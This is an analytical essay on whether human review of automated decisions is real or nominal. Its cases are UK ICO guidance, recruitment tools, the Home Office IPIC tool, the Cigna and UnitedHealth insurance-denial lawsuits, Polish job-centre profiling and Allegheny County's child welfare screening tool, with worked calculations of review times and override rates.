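British law no longer prohibits most solely automated decisions, so a company can admit that nobody decided. It must then provide safeguards. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), these include information about the decision as well as the human intervention and the right to contest familiar from the GDPR. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.)

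The ICO warns against confusing this later intervention with human involvement in the original decision, because that involvement determines whether the safeguards are needed. It wants the person who intervenes to be trained, to see all the relevant data and to have the power to change the outcome. In theory, that person may be better equipped than a hiring manager who was involved from the start.

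But a reviewer may act too late to change the outcome. By law, a company has one month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. Suppose that software rejects a job applicant on 1 March, she asks for a review on 5 March, and the employer fills the post on 20 March. A reviewer who finds on 2 April that the software misread her application has met the deadline, and may even reverse the rejection in the file, but the job is no longer available. Human intervention works better for something like a credit card, which the bank can still issue a month later.

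Spot checks satisfy neither requirement. If a manager examines every twentieth rejection, the other nineteen applicants have had no human involvement. The ICO explains that the check doesn't count as intervention either, because the applicant did not ask for it. Spot checks can still help reveal whether the software makes mistakes.

Companies have a reason to claim that a person was involved in a decision, because they then don't have to provide the safeguards required for automated ones. An employer who says that a manager decided, for example, doesn't have to offer rejected applicants a review. If it later turns out that the manager only clicked to approve the system's decision, the employer will probably have breached the safeguards as well, since it never thought it needed them.

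### Hiring managers and the candidates they don't read

The ICO found this pattern when it looked at recruitment. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, it engaged with "a selection of employers" who used automated tools to sift applicants. Such tools commonly analyse written applications or skills tests and score each candidate's fit for the role. The recruiter sets the weights for traits such as adaptability or resourcefulness.

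Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select who went on to the next stage. The ICO concluded that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too much on the scores when many people applied. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

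The ICO's evidence is useful for showing how a human review can become nominal without anyone planning it, but it doesn't support an estimate for the whole country. The employers weren't a random sample, and the ICO writes "most" and "frequently" without giving percentages. It also quotes a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks, in which 37 percent of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. That figure covers employers who admit to automation, so it doesn't measure how often a claimed human review is nominal.

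The ICO's case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the decisions about the red candidates solely automated.

This manager was allowed to refuse the tool's advice. She had access to the answers and could have moved a red candidate forward. The ICO based its conclusion on what she did with the red candidates, not on what she was allowed to do, and the conclusion applies only to them. A green candidate in the same round had meaningful human involvement, because the same manager weighed up their answers. A reviewer therefore has to classify each decision separately, since a statement about "our process" may not hold for the people who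 complain, even if it is true for those who were hired.

Averages hide this difference. Suppose 400 people apply, and a manager spends eight minutes on each of the 70 best scorers and six seconds on each of the other 330:

| | Candidates | Time per candidate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read properly | 70 | 8 minutes | 560 minutes |
| Glanced at | 330 | 6 seconds | 33 minutes |
| All | 400 | about 1.5 minutes | 593 minutes |

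A reviewer who sorts the log by score can see that the manager spent only six seconds each on five out of six applications. The employer can still truthfully report that the manager spent almost ten hours on the applications, or an average of a minute and a half on each. Either figure would suggest that the manager reviewed them, if hastily.

For fit scores, the ICO rejects the argument that people shaped the decisions when recruiters chose the weights, because the design phase ends long before anyone applies and can't alter a particular outcome. But it accepts that some software only carries out a rule a person has set. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* gives the example of a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type, which falls outside the new provisions.

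The two positions are compatible, but the line between them has to be drawn carefully. If an employer decides that nobody without a driving licence can have a delivery job, a person has already decided the outcome for every applicant without one, and the software only looks up a fact. If the employer rejects everyone with a fit score below 40, a person has chosen the number, but the model's assessment still determines which applicants fall below it. Calling the cut-off a human rule would let any employer make a score-based rejection count as a human decision by setting a threshold.

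The ICO therefore says that employers must either apply the safeguards or make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate. In its example of adequate involvement, a recruiter goes through all the scores, answers and profiles, has other material such as CVs, and then decides. That is demanding for an employer who bought the tool to avoid reading 400 applications. If the manager in the table spent eight minutes on every candidate, she would need 53 hours instead of ten. With large numbers of applicants, it is probably more honest to admit that the decisions are automated and offer a proper review to those who ask, even though the job may be filled before the review takes place.

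### IPIC and the price of saying no

Hiring managers neglect low-scoring applicants because reading their applications takes time and rarely seems worth it. Software can add to this neglect by making it quicker to agree than to disagree. This would matter a good deal for a tool at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

The "Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases" (IPIC) tool automatically identifies migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The campaign group needed a year of freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents about it.

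The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023) is a November 2023 user guide for staff in Reporting and Offender Management. It gives instructions for accepting a recommendation, rejecting it, putting it on hold and changing a decision afterwards. Staff can therefore refuse IPIC's recommendations, which makes it better in this respect than a tool that only lets them confirm.

Under the ICO's criteria, whether an official can influence a decision before it is applied depends on what happens after someone accepts the recommendation. If acceptance only sends the case to another official, who examines it afresh, that official can still refuse. If the second official assumes that the first has checked the case, it may pass through both without either judging it. Being able to change a decision helps only until someone acts on it. A reviewer also needs to know whether recommendations on hold wait for an official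 or go ahead after some time.

Authority and discretion depend on the grounds on which an official may reject a recommendation. If the rules let her reject one only because of an error in the data, she has little discretion even when she knows that a family's circumstances have changed. Competence depends on whether she can see why IPIC picked this person. Without the reasons, she can check the name and the file but not the recommendation itself.

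Outsiders have limited means of answering these questions. In *Home Office* (2024), a November decision on a request for IPIC's business rules, the ICO allowed the ministry to withhold parts of them under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls. The decision concerned public access to the rules, not the quality of the human review. A court or the ICO may be able to see more than a campaign group can. But an official may have been able to refuse IPIC's recommendation without the migrant being able to verify this.

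The work each option requires matters as much as which options exist. In a hypothetical immigration office, an official has six hours a day to handle 60 recommendations. She spends four minutes reading each one, or four hours in total. She can accept a recommendation with a click, but to reject one she must write an explanation, which takes her twelve minutes. The remaining two hours are enough for ten rejections.

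On a day when 15 recommendations are wrong, she would need three hours to write the explanations, an hour more than she has. She can stay an hour longer, approve the recommendations against five people she would have spared, or read each file for three minutes instead of four, which makes her more likely to overlook a mistake. The last option is the least visible, because her records will show fewer rejections and no sign that she wanted to make more.

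The official could have rejected any one of the 15 cases, but not all 15 within her working day. For any single case, the button worked, she had the authority and twelve minutes were available. A reviewer who tests only one dummy case could easily miss the problem, so he also has to look at the whole queue to see whether an effective refusal was possible in every case.

There are still good reasons to require an explanation. If the official writes that IPIC used an old address, the ministry can correct the data and perhaps find other people with the same error. A written reason also makes it harder for her to spare an acquaintance, and it lets a colleague who later opens the file understand why she departed from the recommendation. It also leaves a record of a person disagreeing with the software and saying why, which Uber could not produce.

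None of this explains why officials should have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. Prejudice can also lead an official to accept one. When a recommendation leads to enforcement, accepting it is the decision that harms someone and that a court may have to examine. An office that records reasons only for rejections will have almost no record of why it acted against the people who may complain.

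Requiring the same explanation for every case would remove the imbalance, but it would take too long. Even a three-minute note for each of the 60 cases would take three hours, and the official has only two left. She would soon be copying IPIC's own grounds into the box. A better arrangement might be to pick six cases at random before she decides and ask for a full explanation of each, whichever way she decides. That takes 72 minutes. For the other cases, she could tick a reason from a short list whether she says yes or no. Saying no would then take no extra work, and the ministry would still get some detailed reasons. It would lose the full written explanation for most rejections, which is a serious loss if mistakes are rare and each one matters.

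### What a file can prove

Some of the criteria leave traces on paper, and for others someone has to watch people work or test the system. The division is roughly this:

| Criterion | Documents that help | What needs observation or a test |
|---|---|---|
| Influence before the decision is applied | Times of the review and of the final action | Whether a rejection really holds the action back |
| Authority | Job descriptions, access rights in the software | Whether superiors let rejections stand |
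| Discretion | Permitted grounds for rejecting an output | Which grounds staff believe they may use |
| Competence | Training records, a copy of the screen | Whether staff recognise a wrong output |
| Actual consideration | Logs of which files staff opened, and for how long | Whether they read and weighed what they opened |
| Equal effort | Number of steps for accepting and for rejecting | Time each takes, and what staff do when the queue is long |

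Documents can refute a claim of human review more easily than they can confirm it. If the log shows that nobody opened a red candidate's answers, then nobody considered them, even if the manager signed the decision. But a record that she had the answers open for four minutes doesn't prove that she read them. Similarly, Uber's protocols could have disproved its case if they had forbidden staff to overrule the software, but they could not prove that staff had carried out the thorough investigation they required.

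The ICO's draft would improve the records of reviews that people request after an automated decision. It tells organisations to record how the reviewer carried out the review and to use systems with an audit trail of the key decision points. For a reviewer, the most useful entry is one that the software couldn't have generated, such as a remark about a gap in a CV or a note of what a driver said on the phone. A field that reads "reviewed, no issues" on 300 files adds little evidence beyond the click itself.

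People work more carefully when an auditor sits next to them, but logs from ordinary weeks can correct for this. If a manager spends four minutes on each low-scoring applicant while the auditor watches, but spent six seconds on each in the month before, the visit shows that she can review an application. The logs are still better evidence of how she rejected the applicant who complained.

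## Health insurance denials: seconds per case and pressure to agree

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they do not consider "medically necessary". Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. An insurer that uses software to pick out claims for rejection still needs that doctor's signature. Patients have sued two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, over how they handled claims before someone signed the denial. The Cigna dispute is mainly about how long doctors spent on each case, and the UnitedHealth dispute is about the consequences staff faced for disagreeing with a forecast.

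### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system uses a list of tests and treatments, each matched to the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. If a clinic bills for a listed test under any other diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial, and one of Cigna's doctors, a "medical director", signs off. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

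That adds up to 100 hours for all the doctors together. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for 78 doctors over the same two months.

The journalists took the 1.2-second average from internal Cigna documents. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases, but ProPublica doesn't explain how the time was measured. The doctors signed in batches, so the figure probably comes from dividing the time for a batch by the number of claims in it. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides' lawyers, but gives no other number.

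A reviewer can calculate the maximum average time per claim from the number of denials and the working time available, without knowing how the time per claim was recorded. According to the scorecard, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had about 40 working days. If she had worked only on PxDx for eight hours a day, she would have averaged 9.5 seconds per claim. Working twelve hours every day of both months would have raised this to 21 seconds. The count of denials is the weak point, because former Cigna doctors were the ones who said that the numbers in the spreadsheet were denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about them.

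### What the seconds can prove

Nobody can read a patient's file in ten seconds, so if the count is right, the doctors did not read the files. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, also told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna rejects that description, but its own account doesn't mention doctors reading the file either. Its lawyers write that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial if they agreed. The software had already compared the procedure and the code with the policy. A doctor who looks at them again can check that comparison but can't find out whether the patient needed the test.

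Reviews that lasted only seconds don't prove that the denials were wrong. If a policy covers a nerve test only for certain diseases and the bill names a sprained ankle, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on the file would probably still deny the claim. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and its best argument is that its coverage policies determined the outcome of these claims before they arrived. The software would then only be applying a human rule, like the driving-licence requirement for delivery jobs.

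The argument fails for patients whose need doesn't show in the codes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer read his record seven months after the test and found it justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't establish an error rate for 300,000 denials, but it shows a mistake that the codes alone would not have revealed and that a Cigna doctor missed on appeal.

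The medical directors had the authority to refuse a denial, but neither the time nor the information to do so. Other people at Cigna had both at an earlier stage. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience", and Cigna added the test. For most of those patients, that was when a person made the decision, so a reviewer who questions only the doctors who signed the letters will miss it.

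### The state of the Cigna case

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal court in California dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their insurance plans in March 2025, but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broken California's unfair competition law. Discovery, in which each side hands over documents and answers questions, is nearly complete. By August 2026 Cigna had produced almost 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and lawyers had begun to question its witnesses under oath. On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Under the proposed timetable, Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the request.

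No court has yet ruled on the 1.2-second figure. The best evidence would be a log of when a doctor opened each batch, how many claims it contained and when she submitted it. A list of the denials that doctors declined to sign would also help, although override rates are imperfect evidence too.

### A forecast that only guides

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for people who leave hospital but can't go home yet. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others. Among other things, it forecasts how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people.

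UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the company uses nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities. Coordinators can approve further days, and if they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these physicians can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool's forecast to prepare for discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

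On this account the forecast is advisory, but it can still affect when coverage ends. Suppose two women are recovering from the same kind of hip fracture at the same pace, and both could manage at home from day 12. The tool forecasts 14 days for one and 20 for the other, and the coordinator schedules each review for the day before the forecast end date. The first woman loses her coverage about six days before the second, although the same doctor applies the same criteria to both. The medical grounds alone would justify either denial, so the forecast is not the final rationale and only determines when each case is reviewed.

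### A target of one percent

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues allege a much stricter system, in which UnitedHealth doesn't permit employees to depart from the tool's recommendations and disciplines or dismisses those who do. Internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor thought. The newsletter is a secondary source. UnitedHealth maintains that clinical judgment governs the coordinators' schedules and that nH Predict plays no part in denials.

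If the report is right, the target could remove a coordinator's power to refuse without changing her job description. Suppose she looks after 20 patients whose forecasts add up to 300 days, and the 1 percent applies to the total, so she can go over by three days. One patient has a forecast of 15 days but can't yet climb the stairs to his flat, and his therapist asks for another week. She is allowed to approve it, she knows the patient, and approving takes a minute. But the extra week would bring her total to 307 days, so she would have to miss her target, cut a total of four days from other patients' stays, or refer him to a medical director who may end his stay. If the 1 percent applied to each patient separately, she could extend his stay by less than four hours.

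Refusal here meets every condition for being effective except that the person refusing must be able to bear the consequences. Those consequences also get worse with repeated refusals. A coordinator who exceeds the forecast once may get a remark from her manager, but she may lose her job if she does it every month. As in the immigration office, a reviewer who tests only one dummy case would miss this.

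Comparing stays with forecasts can also be harmless, as an insurer might want to know which patients stay longer than expected because nobody has arranged care at home. The key question is how the insurer treats an employee who misses the target and has a documented medical reason. A reviewer can find this out from appraisal forms, bonus rules and warning letters, preferably from before and after the insurer introduced the tool. The same question applies to Cigna's scorecards, though ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna penalised slow doctors.

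### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law displaces most of the plaintiffs' claims, as reported in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court has to establish whether they did, but it doesn't have to decide whether Lokken needed a twentieth day. As one theory of damages, the patients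 argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the promised review process. On that theory, even a patient whose denial was medically correct may have lost money.

UnitedHealth had produced staff evaluation documents only for medical directors, and the patients also wanted performance metrics for the staff who deal with patients directly. A magistrate judge largely agreed with them in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for both care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records should show whether the incentives changed. It must also hand over documents about whether it designed the tool to replace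 physicians' judgment, but not the source code and data. That division is sensible for this dispute because the code might explain the tool's forecasts, but it would not show what happens to a nurse who allows more days than the tool predicts.

The judge refused the patients' request for policies from inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, because naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict there. The patients cite a US Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and the tool in the same month, so stricter staff could also explain the rise. The rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals would have made a useful comparison, because if denials rose just as much there, the tool was probably not the main cause.

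UnitedHealth has also agreed to produce the number of notices ending coverage. The patients' lawyers could use that number to repeat the Cigna calculation and work out how much time 122 medical directors could have spent on each case.

The public filings since March don't show what the personnel records contain. In May, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce documents. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the deadline for the patients' expert declarations to mid-September. The August dispute was about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence concerning premiums. No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. Two patients, Carol Clemens and William Hull, were still suing in their own names in February, but UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended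 Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, lists representatives of their estates instead.

### Reversals on appeal

Arguments about both lawsuits have used data on appeals. The "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the Lokken complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports the rest of the allegation, that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. It also reports that across Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

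For every 10,000 denials, the two sets of figures give the following result, if every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one right:

| | Appealed | Reversed | Possible number of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint | 20 | 18 | 18 to 9,998 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 1,200 | 960 | 960 to 9,760 |

The lower number is correct if every denial without an appeal was right, and the higher number if every one was wrong. The complaint's 90 percent is compatible with almost any error rate. The Medicare Advantage figures are more informative because they imply that nearly one in ten denials, or more, were wrong.

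Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to appeal, which would mean that appealed denials are wrong more often than the rest. But a frail patient with an equally strong case may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that she can. PxDx denials often involved sums too small to be worth the trouble of appealing. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, either. Cigna says its doctors would overturn a denial if they received new information showing that the test was necessary. In that case, the first doctor may have made a reasonable decision with the information she had, and the reversal is evidence that she had too little. An insurer might also give in because arguing over a $350 bill costs more than paying it. An upheld denial can also be wrong, as van Terheyden's first appeal shows.

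Reversals are also weak evidence about the software. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators who found that about 95 percent of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, and 97 percent where naviHealth had handled the request. Both rates are alarming, but a two-point gap is little evidence about nH Predict. After the PxDx report, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about a reversal rate of about 80 percent, according to ProPublica, and asked what would follow if that rate were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans. Her caution was necessary because the rate came from requests for approval before treatment, whereas PxDx is used on bills after treatment.

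A random sample of denials that nobody appealed would be much better evidence. Independent doctors could review 400 of these files as they stood on the day of the denial and estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. At 20 minutes per file, this would take about 133 hours, not much longer than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 claims.

How much a successful appeal helps depends on when the denial's effects became irreversible. Cigna emphasises that PxDx applies after treatment and never denies care. If a denial results only in an unpaid bill, winning an appeal seven months later can undo most of the harm. But a patient who leaves a nursing facility because her coverage has ended can't get back the weeks of rehabilitation she missed, even if she wins.

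### What the law requires of the reviewer

Federal rules require a Medicare Advantage plan to consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. The agency that runs Medicare said in February 2024 that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. The word "alone" is open to the same dispute as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

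California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by barring software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The patients suing Cigna argue that an older provision in the same section of California's Health and Safety Code already reserved such decisions for physicians.

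Arizona passed HB 2175 in 2025. From July 2026, it requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source. A doctor probably couldn't review 121,000 denials this way in two months. But the law doesn't help patients in Medicare Advantage plans, like Lokken, because federal law largely displaces state rules for those plans.

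All three sets of rules require a review, but none of these provisions requires a record proving that it took place. They set no minimum review time and don't require a log of the documents the doctor opened. California requires the software to be open to inspection, and regulators elsewhere can audit insurers, but inspecting the software won't show whether a doctor read the file. The provisions also don't address targets like the one at naviHealth. If a coordinator referred a patient to avoid missing her target, and a doctor then signed after a proper review, the file would look entirely compliant.

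Regulators could start by comparing the number of denials each doctor signs per month with the hours she works, which would at least expose impossible workloads. Cigna's scorecards already included the number of denials.

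## Job centres in Poland and child welfare in Allegheny County: what override rates show

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that human reviewers change or reject. Staff in Polish job centres changed about one output in 170, while child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected about a third of their software's strongest recommendations. Every override is a refusal, but these two rates alone don't show that the Polish review was nominal or that the American one was real. A software fault in Allegheny County produced better evidence of whether workers could refuse.

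### Three profiles for the unemployed

In 2014 the Polish government gave its job centres a program that sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program scored 24 items. Eight, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records. A counsellor supplied the other 16 by interviewing the person and ticking the closest answers on lists that the person couldn't see.

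The profile determined what help someone could apply for, and nobody could appeal against it. Profile I was for people likely to find work soon, and covered 2 percent of the unemployed according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Profile II, with 65 percent, gave access to the widest range of support. The remaining 33 percent were in profile III, which excluded them from most programmes. They could join a few special ones, but job centres hardly ever ran these.

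Counsellors could change the profile on their screens. According to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, they did so in 0.58 percent of cases, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had done it at least once.

Counsellors could therefore override the system, but doing so was unattractive. They had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could check, and a green warning on the screen stated that the system registered every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had little time to form their own view. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, looks beyond the psychology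 of over-reliance and traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

### Influence without an override

The override rate does not measure all of the counsellors' influence, because they could also affect a profile before the program calculated it. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients if she thought their main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

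A counsellor who chooses answers to get a particular result doesn't need to override it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff in some offices adjusted profiles to what the unemployed person wanted, while staff in many others treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Counsellors could therefore still have influenced many results despite the low override rate. But this did little to protect unemployed people, because they couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked for them.

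Overrides didn't necessarily help the unemployed. The ministry's manual allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude didn't match his answers. A counsellor who suspected a man of only pretending to want work could use this rule to move him into profile III. The 0.58 percent figure includes changes in both directions.

The government abolished the system in 2019 for other reasons. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had found it ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use.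 The court did not need to decide whether counsellors could effectively refuse a profile.

### What 0.58 percent can mean

Suppose that a share *e* of the software's outputs is wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong outputs, and mistakenly change a share *f* of the right ones. The override rate *r* is then

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the useful overrides, and the second counts the harmful ones. If 5 percent of the Polish profiles were wrong, 500 of every 10,000 people would have a wrong profile. Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, or 58 in 10,000. In the best case, all 58 changes were corrections, so *f* is zero and *c* is 58 divided by 500, or 11.6 percent. At least 442 people would have kept a wrong profile.

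In general, *c* can't be higher than *r* divided by *e*. For the Polish rate, this gives the following limits:

| Share of profiles that are wrong (*e*) | Wrong profiles among 10,000 | Highest possible share corrected (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 58% |
| 5% | 500 | 11.6% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2.9% |

The lowest possible share is zero in every row, because counsellors may have changed 58 profiles that were right. (With three profiles they could also replace one wrong profile with another. That would add a term to the formula, but the upper limits would stay the same.)

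A low override rate does little harm if the software almost never makes a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, counsellors who changed nothing would leave ten people in 10,000 with a wrong profile. Making 58 changes would do more damage, because at least 48 of them would be wrong. But the low rate still would not show that a counsellor could have helped any of the ten.

High override rates are no better as proof. If 500 of 10,000 profiles were wrong and counsellors changed 2,000, at least 1,500 of those changes would be mistakes. A counsellor who changed every fifth profile without reading it would reach the same 20 percent rate, changing about 100 of the 500 wrong profiles and 1,900 of the 9,500 right ones.

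The Polish rate is therefore damning only if many of the profiles were wrong. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) gives reasons to think they were. It reports that the data about the unemployed were unreliable, and that the tool's designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. These flaws make an error rate of 0.1 percent hard to believe, but they don't show whether the true rate was 5 or 30 percent. The law also named the three profiles without saying who belonged in which, so it's unclear what a correct profile would have been.

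### A fault in Allegheny County

Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, it estimates the risk of another report and the risk that the authorities will place the child outside the home. It converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score.

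A placement score of 18 or more for any child triggers a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, a worker can still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval. A worker doesn't need that approval to investigate a call with a low score.

The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen scores that differed, usually by little, from those the tool should have shown. The county made the fault public. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it as a natural experiment. The accident had created differences that researchers could not ethically have created themselves, because they would have had to deliberately show workers wrong scores for real children.

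The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with what workers had seen and decided. They excluded calls that the law required workers to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. This left 27,575 records of children from 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017.

The researchers first had to check that workers used the tool, because workers who ignored every score would also ignore the wrong ones. Before the launch, workers investigated 58 percent of the cases that the tool would have flagged if it had been running with correct data. Afterwards, they investigated 71 percent of such cases. The sharp rise in the month of the launch suggests that the tool influenced their decisions.

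Workers nevertheless resisted many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30 percent of the others. The investigations seem to have been justified, since social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

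The results for flags were less clear. Workers declined to investigate 34 percent of all flagged cases and 43 percent of those flagged by mistake, even though each refusal required a supervisor's approval.

### Fewer wrong flags than the percentages suggest

In a second analysis, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) used 23,626 calls and controlled for month, allegation type and individual worker. The basic rates differ from those in the first paper, so the percentages can't be mixed, but the finding about low scores held up. For the same underlying risk, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the tool displayed too low a score as when it displayed the correct one.

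Only 41 calls in this analysis had a mistaken flag. With so few calls, a figure like 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the gap between 57 and 66 percent could easily be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues also found signs of automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a mistaken flag as without one, although this result did not meet their threshold for statistical significance. The investigations that followed were less likely to lead to services.

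The two papers' findings about flags seem to conflict because they rest on different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared wrong flags with all flags, to see whether workers could tell which were wrong. The later analysis compared calls that had a wrong flag with similar calls that had none, to see whether the flag still influenced workers. Both effects can occur if workers recognised some wrong flags and followed others.

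There is therefore strong evidence that workers corrected the tool when they could do so alone, but only weak evidence that they did when they needed approval. This is consistent with needing approval having discouraged them, but 41 calls are too few to establish that. Workers may also have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of investigating a family unnecessarily.

The fault also did not affect calls at random, since the researchers could partly predict from a family's data whether its score would be wrong. Calls with scores that were too low may have been more dangerous than even the corrected scores indicate, and workers may have reacted to that danger. They would still have had a good reason to depart from the score on the screen, but the study would be weaker evidence of how well they detect errors.

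### Why the workers could disagree

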